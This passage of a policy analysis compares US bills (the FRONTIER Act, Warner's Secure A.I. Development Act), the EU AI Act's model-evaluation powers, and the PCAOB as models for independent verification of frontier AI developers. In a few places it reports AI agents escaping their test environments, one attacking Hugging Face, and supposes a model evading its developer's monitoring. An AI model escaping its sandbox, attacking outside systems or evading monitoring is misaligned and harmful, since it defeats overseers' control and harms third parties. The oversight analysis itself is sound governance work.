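The IVO would report at least every six months. Its report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the text before the government read it. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about each recommendation, and the IVO would have another seven to give its opinion on whether that was enough. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. Any imminent catastrophic risk would have to be reported to the Secretary within 72 hours.

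However, an IVO could not stop a release. Under the bill, regulations would determine when a correction becomes compulsory, and only the Secretary could suspend work on a model or suspend its use.

The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Redactions were the main weakness of METR's November study at Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could read the complete report and its supporting materials, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that looked too broad. Journalists couldn't use freedom-of-information requests to obtain the documents the government received.

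### What would be left for Congress

After passing the law, Congress would mainly receive reports. The most useful might come from the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The Comptroller General would report each year to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they could meet demand, what kept others out of the market, and how independent the licensed IVOs were of the AI industry, and would also recommend changes to the law.

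The Comptroller General doesn't work for the Commerce Secretary, so the committees would have a second opinion on whether the Secretary's appointee was licensing the right organizations. But the Comptroller General's report would cover the market, not the safety of particular companies. The Under Secretary would send Congress a separate annual report on safety incidents, but it would be anonymized and aggregated, so members couldn't use it to find out which developer had lost control of a model.

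Congress would hear much sooner about emergency orders, which would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last at most 45 days, and could end sooner if the company asked for a hearing. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Within three days of issuing or renewing an order, the Secretary would have to send it, with the reasons, to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers. The committees could summon and question the Secretary but could not cancel the order. The Under Secretary couldn't block it either, because the Secretary would only have to consult that official.

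According to the Office of Representative Trahan, no other federal actor could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The bill's text names the president among those bound by this rule. If a future White House ordered a company to withdraw a model for that reason without the written findings and notice to Congress, the company could ask a court to declare the order unenforceable.

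### How long the FRONTIER Act would take

The dates below assume that the president signs the bill on March 1, 2027, and that the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO that can take on a client on March 1, 2028. Every other date after enactment follows from a deadline in the bill.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The act becomes law, and its limits on state laws apply at once |
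| August 28, 2027 | The 180-day deadline for licensing rules and for a channel to report incidents |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have published safety frameworks and hired annual auditors; the Comptroller General's first report is due; the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO |
| March 1, 2029 | Existing very large developers must have hired an IVO |
| About September 1, 2029 | A developer that waited until the deadline receives its IVO's first report |

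The wait for the first IVO report could thus last two and a half years, whereas METR began work inside Anthropic 33 days after the company's promise. This comparison makes the voluntary system look somewhat better than it is, since most companies have not admitted anyone on METR's terms, but two and a half years is still a long time to go without a licensed verifier.

It could take even longer, because the bill sets no date for the first license. The one-year period for developers starts only when the Under Secretary licenses an IVO that can take on work, so if that never happened, the duty to hire one would never begin. An Under Secretary who disliked the program could publish the rules, find fault with every applicant, and stop the assessments without missing a deadline. Congress could guard against this by naming a substitute, for example by having CAISI do the assessments if no IVO had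 a license within 18 months.

Unlicensed auditors would start work before any IVO was licensed. They would have their own right of access to records, staff and systems, although a developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. On this timetable, the Comptroller General's first report on the IVO market would be due the day the first IVO got its license, so the committees would learn little from it except that the market was nearly empty.

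State laws would lose their force on the day of enactment, before the federal requirements took effect. This might not matter much for audits, because the first in Illinois are likely in 2028 and the federal ones would be due by March of that year. It matters more for incident reports, because Illinois will require them within 72 hours starting in January 2027, while the federal government would have until August 28 to set up its own reporting channel. For almost six months, a developer whose model had escaped its control might have no duty under these state or federal laws to report it.

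### The quarrel over state laws

The bill's critics have written more about this gap than about who appoints the Under Secretary. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on frontier auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date. But it asked for clearer auditing provisions and for state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

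*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an AI safety forum, is harsher. It points out that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws that the act would displace, although the federal version might not survive court review. The post calls this "a bold bet." It also notes that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections and that the FRONTIER Act has none. The omission matters to verifiers because an employee who fears dismissal will be less willing to tell a visiting IVO what the company's records leave out.

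Obernolte and Trahan had already narrowed the bill's limits on state laws during seven weeks of comments on the June draft. The introduced text restricts states only on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The narrower limits won over at least one opponent. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, defends a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

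Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organized the September letter from twenty groups asking for mandatory audits, fought the June draft hard. Its president, Brad Carson, called the override of state laws a "generational mistake," according to a report carried by ArcaMax, and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Carson argued that a federal ceiling would stop states from responding to new harms. He did not object to audits, so his group could plausibly support a bill that kept the same audits but replaced the ceiling with a federal minimum.

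OpenAI's lobbyists back parts of the FRONTIER Act. A company that expects 50 legislatures to write their own audit rules has reason to prefer a single set, even a demanding one. OpenAI's smaller competitors would face fewer requirements under the bill, because only very large developers must hire an IVO. This partly answers the criticism that audit rules favor big firms. In its agreement with METR, Anthropic has already accepted much of what section 5(e) would require. The practical changes for Anthropic would be that it could no longer exclude whole categories of information, such as model architecture, or end outside assessment altogether.

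### Government testers in the Senate bills

Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his main bill would require government testing before release and divide the work between a new board and the NSA. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that he would introduce it on July 21, two days before the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists Warner's bill as S. 5061.

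The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) would place the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Five officials would each choose at least one member: the institute's director, the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, and the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Secretary would add experts from outside the government, including some who work for AI developers. Congress would not vote on any of these appointments.

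Because five officials would split the appointments, the board would be harder for any one of them to control than an Under Secretary who answers to a single boss. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and elect their own chair. After the first round of appointments, the board would vote on replacements. A member who broke the conflict-of-interest policy would lose the seat. Within 60 days of a member's first appointment, the Commerce Secretary would also have to decide whether to bar the member from classified information, and a barred member would have to leave. A Secretary who disliked another official's choice could try to use this power to remove the member, although only at the start of a term.

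The board would work out which capabilities make a model dangerous and recommend good practices, but it would not inspect anyone. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The weights would let the center's staff test the model directly, even with the company's safeguards removed. But the duty covers only the model and gives the NSA no right to interview employees or read the company's record of earlier accidents, both of which an IVO could demand.

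After its tests, the NSA would issue guidance that the company could ignore. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes the result as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime." A company that skipped the checkpoint would have a week to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. If it didn't, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, the fine would be a small price for the richest developers to pay for an early release, but courts could set it higher.

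Warner's plan would be faster than the FRONTIER Act because its testers already have an office. If it were also enacted on March 1, 2027, the Commerce Secretary would have to set up the board by May 30, and its members would have to meet by June 29. The duty to give the NSA access has no separate starting date, so the center might receive its first model that spring. The bill's definition of a frontier model is a likely cause of delay because it depends on dangerous capabilities and has no computing-power threshold. Until the board decided how to measure those capabilities, a company could argue that its new model wasn't a frontier model.

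Representative Gottheimer, whose American AI Security Act would also have the NSA do the testing, objects that outside organizations lack security clearances. Warner's bill partly meets this objection by having the Commerce Secretary sponsor each board member, including the outsiders, for a top-secret clearance. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent provision for IVOs. If the government had classified evidence that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal a company's weights, an IVO without clearances might have to judge the company's security without seeing that evidence.

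Another Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would place a safety board in the Commerce Department and give it access to models 45 days before release. Three more weeks would help testers, since some weaknesses appear only after long experiments. But companies would lobby hard against the delay, because they would earn nothing from a finished model during that time.

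Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would instead give the work to the Department of Energy. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the secretary would have 90 days to do so, and a company that refused to cooperate would face fines of at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. Hawley introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee that day. LegisLetter lists no later action.

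### One senator's objection

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs that committee, was working on his own AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. By September 29, 2026, their talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that both senators had ruled out committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that they still had no agreement. He said the committee could now take up a bill only between the election and the start of the new Congress.

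On the same day, Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate. Senators can save weeks of floor time by passing a bill without a recorded vote if none of them objects, but Cruz objected. Warner wanted the government to test models before release, while Cruz said he preferred "independent judges."

If Cruz meant federal judges, they would be better protected from political pressure than the Under Secretary or any member of Warner's board, because the Senate confirms them and the president can't dismiss them. But judges decide on the evidence the parties bring. A court could not rule on whether a model was too dangerous to release unless somebody had already tested it, and the developer would have most of the relevant facts. Judges would have a more manageable task under the FRONTIER Act. A company could challenge a final emergency order in the federal district court in Washington, and the judge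 would review a decision that officials had already explained in writing.

The objection blocked only the request for unanimous consent. Warner could still have sought an ordinary vote, but he would have needed time on the Senate's calendar and 60 votes to end debate. The White House accord, which six companies signed that same Tuesday, required only their consent and the president's.

### After the November elections

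Voters then changed the makeup of Congress. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills and advise Congress after accidents.

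The existing bills will not benefit directly, because every bill that the old Congress has failed to pass lapses when the new one begins in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, Warner's bills, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Gottheimer's bill would all have to be reintroduced under new numbers and start again in committee. Democrats will chair those committees, so Cruz will no longer decide what the Senate Commerce Committee takes up, though he will keep his right to object.

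Trahan has started rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary of the new version on November 19 but had not published the full text. According to the summary, states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, the danger METR studied at Anthropic, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

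Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that under a federal minimum, someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective." A court could reasonably decide either way on the Illinois audit law. Its penalties are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which suggests it is less protective. But it covers any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, regardless of spending. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it.

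Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill could pass the House without his support. In the Senate, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and those would be harder to find if the bill had no Republican author. If the president vetoed it, the House Democrats would be about 30 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. Trahan is therefore giving up some Republican support, which she may need later, to keep the states' power to go further.

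Speakers at a Washington conference on December 1 doubted that Congress would act soon. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect a president to sign a comprehensive AI bill within a year. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wasn't confident either. He said his own colleagues were considering mandatory audits and faced the question of what to do when companies select and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures before requiring one, perhaps by borrowing from international standards bodies.

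Schruers has a point, but it applies less to the government testing in Warner's bill, where the NSA could examine a model while the board was still writing its methods. Under the FRONTIER Act, verification can't begin until the rules are written and an IVO is licensed. If Congress passed the bill in March 2028 and each later step took as long as in the timetable above, the largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until March 2030.

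## The EU AI Act: lawmakers approve the powers, the Commission picks the experts

The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have outside experts test a frontier model without the developer's consent. Two lawmaking bodies approved this power in 2024: the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, in which ministers from the 27 national governments vote. The Commission, which supervises developers through a department called the AI Office, chooses the experts on its own.

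### From written questions to a model's weights

The act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk," meaning those trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

The AI Office starts with written questions. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information needed to show that it is complying with the act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

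If the developer's answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its agreement. Suppose a developer reported that its model refused 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. The office could request the test records under Article 91. If they covered only short conversations, it could use Article 92 to test how the model responded after fifty messages.

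Article 92 gives few details about the extent of access. It mentions source code, application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends a model prompts and receives its answers, and "further appropriate technical means and tools." The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is more specific. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can extend to every level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs of the testers' activity. With those logs, a developer could read the testers' prompts, work out which weakness they suspected, and fix only that one.

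No voluntary agreement gives outsiders this much access to a model. But unlike the FRONTIER Act, neither Article 92 nor the regulation gives outside experts an explicit right to interview anyone. The office can send written questions, but the company's lawyers can draft the answers.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is only a first step, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants them to disclose these decisions in a common public format. An Article 92 evaluation would partly address her concern, because the Commission's experts could keep testing after the developer had stopped.

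Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, if it initially finds that the developer has broken the act and sees a risk of serious damage.

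### The experts and the scientific panel

The Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do it. It can find these experts through a public call for applicants or a procurement contract, or choose them from the scientific panel. Unlike licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, they do not depend on the developer for their appointment.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't say that such a contract always disqualifies an expert, which is probably sensible. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI, so an automatic ban would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators. However, the regulation leaves the Commission to decide how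 close a connection must be to disqualify an expert.

A developer may object in writing to an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the act's criteria. This high bar should stop companies from using objections to get rid of demanding evaluators.

The Commission has already hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities and carry out technical assessments on demand, ITPro reports. The other members are the consulting firm Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory. If it appointed the consortium to evaluate a particular model, the Commission would have to examine the firms' business with AI developers. A consulting firm's ties to a developer can be large, as Accenture's partnership with Anthropic shows.

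The scientific panel is the act's main source of independent advice. Under *Article 68*, the Commission selects its members for their expertise in AI, and they must be independent of every AI developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the other rules:

- The panel has at most 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed.
- Each EU country, as well as Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets at least one member and at most three, if it has suitable applicants.
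- At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries, which leaves room for 12 experts from elsewhere.
- Members cannot work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the public can read their declarations of interest.

The panel can, by majority vote, send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. The office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to ask for information, evaluate the model or demand changes. The panel cannot question a company directly. If it wants a developer's internal records, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office can still refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate.

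### Which rules Parliament can stop

Parliament and the Council left many details of the AI Act to the Commission. How much control they kept over each detail depends on whether the Commission sets it through a delegated act or an implementing act.

A delegated act changes or supplements the law itself. For example, the Commission could use one to raise the computing threshold for systemic risk. It would have to notify Parliament and the Council, and either could stop the change by objecting within three months, or within six if either asked for more time. If neither objected, the new threshold would take effect by deemed consent.

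An implementing act sets out how to apply the law. Here the Commission submits its draft to a committee of officials from the member states. The committee can block the draft if, normally, 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population vote against it. If Parliament objects that the draft exceeds the Commission's powers under the law, the Commission must reconsider it but can still adopt it.

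Articles 68 and 92 both call for implementing acts, which the Commission adopts with the approval of a committee of national officials. Parliament therefore approved evaluations in principle but had no vote on whether they should include a model's weights or employee-level access. The Commission decided that, with the committee's approval, after a public consultation described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The committee also approved the rules for choosing experts, but the Commission applies them without consulting Parliament or the member states about any individual.

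It makes sense for the Commission to pick the experts, because sixty parliamentary hearings for part-time advisers would take months, and few members of Parliament could judge whether a candidate knew how to test a model for deception. The case for Parliament voting on the depth of access is stronger, because members can weigh a company's trade secrets against public safety without technical training. A developer might also argue in court that the general wording of Article 92 doesn't authorize everything in the regulation, which would be harder if Parliament had written the list of access levels into the act.

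### Five years from proposal to first questions

The Commission proposed the act more than five years before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposed the act |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament and then the Council approved it |
| June 13, 2024 | The presidents of both institutions signed it |
| March 7, 2025 | The Commission adopted the rules for the scientific panel |
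| June 1, 2026 | The Commission appointed the panel |
| July 20, 2026 | The Commission adopted the rules for evaluations, which took effect on August 10 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers began |
| August 24, 2026 | The AI Office sent its first requests for information |
| November 6, 2026 | The office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

Negotiations between lawmakers account for more than half of this time, but they also produced the rules for general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal lacked. Lawmakers wrote those rules only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a faster legislature might have passed a law without Article 92.

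The Commission was also slow when it didn't have to wait for a legislature. Applications for the scientific panel closed on September 14, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*. The appointments came more than eight months later, on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24. Mondaq gives August 29, but Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. The questions covered copyright, safety and the use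 of outside evaluators.

Lawyers describe the legal force of these letters differently. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the first ones were titled "Simple request for information." For some other AI systems, companies may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The distinction hasn't mattered so far. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that all the companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

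The November questions were about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, as OpenAI's did before attacking Hugging Face. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models had caused them. Companies must report such incidents and had sent reports, but she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The scientific panel also contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

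By early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a report in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. But Virkkunen told reporters the following month that requests for information always come first and that investigations were a possible next step. Constantin also found that lawyers disagreed about whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents were being tested inside the companies, while many of the act's duties concern models on the European market.

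The Commission may also lack the equipment. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the laboratories. In an open letter summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), several nonprofits and two members of Parliament urge EU leaders to act faster and to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to verify what developers say about their own models. Article 92 already allows this, so they are in effect asking for staff, equipment and the will to use them.

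### The watchdog on whom Parliament and the Council couldn't agree

Parliament does vote on who heads one EU watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS checks how EU institutions, including the Commission, handle personal data, and supervises their use of AI. Parliament and the Council must agree on the appointment, which lasts five years. Wojciech Wiewiórowski's term ran from December 6, 2019, to early December 2024.

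By then the search for a successor was already late. The Commission draws up the shortlist, and it was so slow that Parliament could not hear the four candidates until January 16, 2025, according to Linkomies's *Appointment of the next EDPS is delayed*. Parliament's civil liberties committee then held a secret ballot. Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, won with 32 votes, and Wiewiórowski came third with 26, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs choose Bruno Gencarelli as top candidate for EU data protection watchdog*. The member states' ambassadors backed Wiewiórowski and put Gencarelli second.

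Two rounds of negotiations failed. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament and EU Council unable to agree on appointment* that both sides voted again on April 7 and 8 and chose the same men.

Each candidate's supporters could question the other's suitability. Gencarelli had spent 12 years in data protection management roles at the Commission, which he would have to oversee as European Data Protection Supervisor. Euronews (2025) reported that privacy academics and a think tank had raised concerns about this. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry after two complaints that the Commission had refused to answer questions about possible conflicts of interest (Stieffatre, *European Ombudsman opens inquiry into process of appointing European Data Protection Supervisor*).

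But Wiewiórowski may have been too independent for some people. He had found the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 illegal and called on it to stop the resulting data transfers. Heise's *Too critical?* raises the possibility that members of Parliament turned against him for such decisions. Nobody can establish this from a secret ballot, but a supervisor seeking reappointment by the institutions he supervises has a reason not to offend them.

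The dispute was still unresolved on December 3, 2026, almost two years after Wiewiórowski's term expired. He had stayed on as caretaker throughout, and the EDPS website still named him as Supervisor. The office kept working and reported a record number of consultations on legislation for 2025, but the damage is harder to measure. In January 2026, a senior official there said the choice mattered for the office's "stability and authority" (Newman, 2026, *Decision on next EU data privacy watchdog head needed*). Kelber (2026), Germany's former data protection commissioner, wrote that this is how to damage independent supervisors. German law had limited his own time as a caretaker to six months.

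A limit like Germany's would have pressured both sides to compromise, but if they had still disagreed, the office would have had no head. An open-ended caretaker avoids that gap but removes much of the pressure. Legislators setting up an AI inspectorate could combine a time limit with a default, such as letting a deputy take over after six months.

Parliament and the Council can agree on an appointment in good time. On March 25, 2026, they appointed Andrés Ritter as European Chief Prosecutor, more than seven months before he took office (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). His seven-year term cannot be renewed. This may have made agreement easier, since no incumbent was seeking reappointment, and it means that Ritter cannot win reappointment by pleasing either institution during an investigation.

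### The Commission as politician and supervisor

The AI Office has no such distance from politics, because it belongs to the Commission, which also proposes laws, promotes the European AI industry and speaks for the EU in trade talks. Critics can object that a body with all these jobs cannot supervise independently. It might postpone an evaluation of OpenAI to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or pursue one more eagerly to help a European competitor. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the Commission is renewing its push for a global AI agreement, which needs American support, while it gathers information from American companies about their accidents. The conflict of interest is real, although there is no public evidence that diplomacy has influenced the AI Office's decisions.

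Parliament votes on each new Commission and can dismiss all the commissioners together by a two-thirds majority. Dismissing them would be far too drastic a response to a dispute over whether to test one model.

Defenders of the arrangement can point to the scientific panel, whose members decide for themselves when to prepare an alert, so the Commission can't prevent them from raising a concern. Members must also publicly declare their interests, which makes it harder for a developer to influence the panel unnoticed.

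These rules do more to protect the panel from AI companies than from the Commission. The Commission picks the members, decides every two years whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair after hearing the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The office can close an alert without acting on it, and the panel regulation doesn't require it to explain the decision publicly. If the panel warned that a model could evade its developer's monitoring and the office closed the alert, Parliament might never hear about it. A modest remedy would be to require the office to send closed alerts, with its reasons for closing them, to a parliamentary committee, which would not require members of Parliament to vote on any expert.

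The other safeguard is the courts. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings, give it at least 21 days to reply and let it see the evidence. The developer can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which are independent of the Commission. This protects well against a supervisor that goes too far, but much less well against one that does too little, because a company that escapes an evaluation has no reason to sue. Parliament or a member state could take the Commission to court for failing to act, but Article 92 provides only that the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations, so the judges would probably find no duty to start one.

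## The US regulator of audit firms and the constitutional limits on Congress

In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects the private firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets. These firms resemble the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, because a listed company chooses and pays its own auditor, and outsiders have to rely on the auditor's report. Congress does not vote on the PCAOB's members. Lawmakers who want more control over AI auditors could require a Senate vote on the official in charge, but the Constitution rules out most of the stronger options.

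### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

Enron, an energy company that had hidden much of its debt, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so it stood to lose a lot of money if it displeased its client. At the time, audit firms mostly reviewed one another. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that its accounts were false too. About a month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with a Senate vote of 99 to 0.

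The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines those that break the rules (SEC, 2026). A firm must register before it can audit a listed company, and to register it must agree to hand over documents and testimony on request, so PCAOB inspectors rely on this consent rather than on search warrants. They visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years.

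Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Suppose an auditor accepted a company's claim to own $200 million of grain without sending anyone to the silos. An inspector could see from the file that nobody had checked, and the board could fine the firm or bar the responsible partner from auditing. The AI equivalent would be a government inspector who reopened a verifier's file on a model and reran some of the verifier's tests.

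The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appoints the PCAOB's five members. It must also approve the board's standards and annual budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*. The Senate confirms the SEC's commissioners but not the board members they appoint.

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from fees on the companies and brokers whose audits it oversees. These fees support a proposed 2027 budget of $350 million, about 23 times what the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the government, had for 2026. Fees on AI developers could pay for an inspectorate in the same way, without an annual appropriation from Congress, but they would not protect it from pressure by whichever official approved its budget.

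### The first chair

On October 25, 2002, the SEC voted three to two to appoint William Webster, a former director of the FBI and the CIA, as the regulator's first chair. Newspapers soon reported that he had headed the audit committee of U.S. Technologies, a small company that faced accusations of fraud. Webster had told the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, about this, but Pitt had not told the other commissioners before they voted. Pitt announced his resignation on November 5, and Webster announced his a week later.

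A Senate hearing might have revealed the problem, because nominees have to disclose their business ties and hostile senators search them for problems. But senators had already confirmed Webster as a judge and as head of the FBI and the CIA, and they might have confirmed him again because of his reputation. A simpler remedy would have been to show every commissioner the candidate's disclosures before the vote.

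Despite the scandal, the SEC declared the board ready to work on April 25, 2003, meeting Sarbanes-Oxley's deadline of 270 days after enactment. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable deadline for licensing the first verifier.

### The attempt to abolish the board

The board's statute nearly failed to protect it from abolition in 2025. On April 30, the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC within a year of enactment, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The House added the plan to President Trump's main budget bill, which it passed 215 to 214 on May 22.

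Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee said the merger would save about $771 million over ten years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee*. Dozens of former regulators and academics urged senators to reject it, mainly arguing that it violated the Byrd Rule, as Ho (2025) describes in *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*. The rule keeps provisions that are not really about the budget out of budget bills of this kind, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority.

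The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who interprets the chamber's rules, ruled on June 19 that the plan fell under the Byrd Rule. Keeping it in the bill would therefore have taken 60 votes, which Flook (2025) judged almost certainly out of reach in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*. The plan was removed from the bill. An AI regulator that Congress created by statute would have the same protection, but only against abolition and only as long as the Senate keeps its 60-vote rule.

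### New members, new inspections

The SEC could reshape the board without a vote in Congress. The board's chair, Erica Williams, whom the SEC had appointed under President Biden, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign. In December the board cut its budget by 9.4 percent, its chair's pay by 52 percent and its other members' pay by 42 percent, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025). One SEC commissioner, who had rejected an earlier budget because of the salaries, defended the SEC's control over them in a statement carried by Mondo Visione: "If we do not oversee those, nobody else can."

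On January 30, 2026, the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis chair of the PCAOB. Another new member, Mark Calabria, came from the White House budget office. Logothetis had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects. Such experience is useful in this job, but it can also make a regulator too sympathetic to the firms. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore reserves exactly two of the five seats for people who are or have been certified public accountants, and requires an accountant to have been out of practice for five years before becoming chair. Logothetis met that requirement because he retired in 2019. Congress could set similar limits for former employees of AI developers, whether or not the Senate voted on each appointee.

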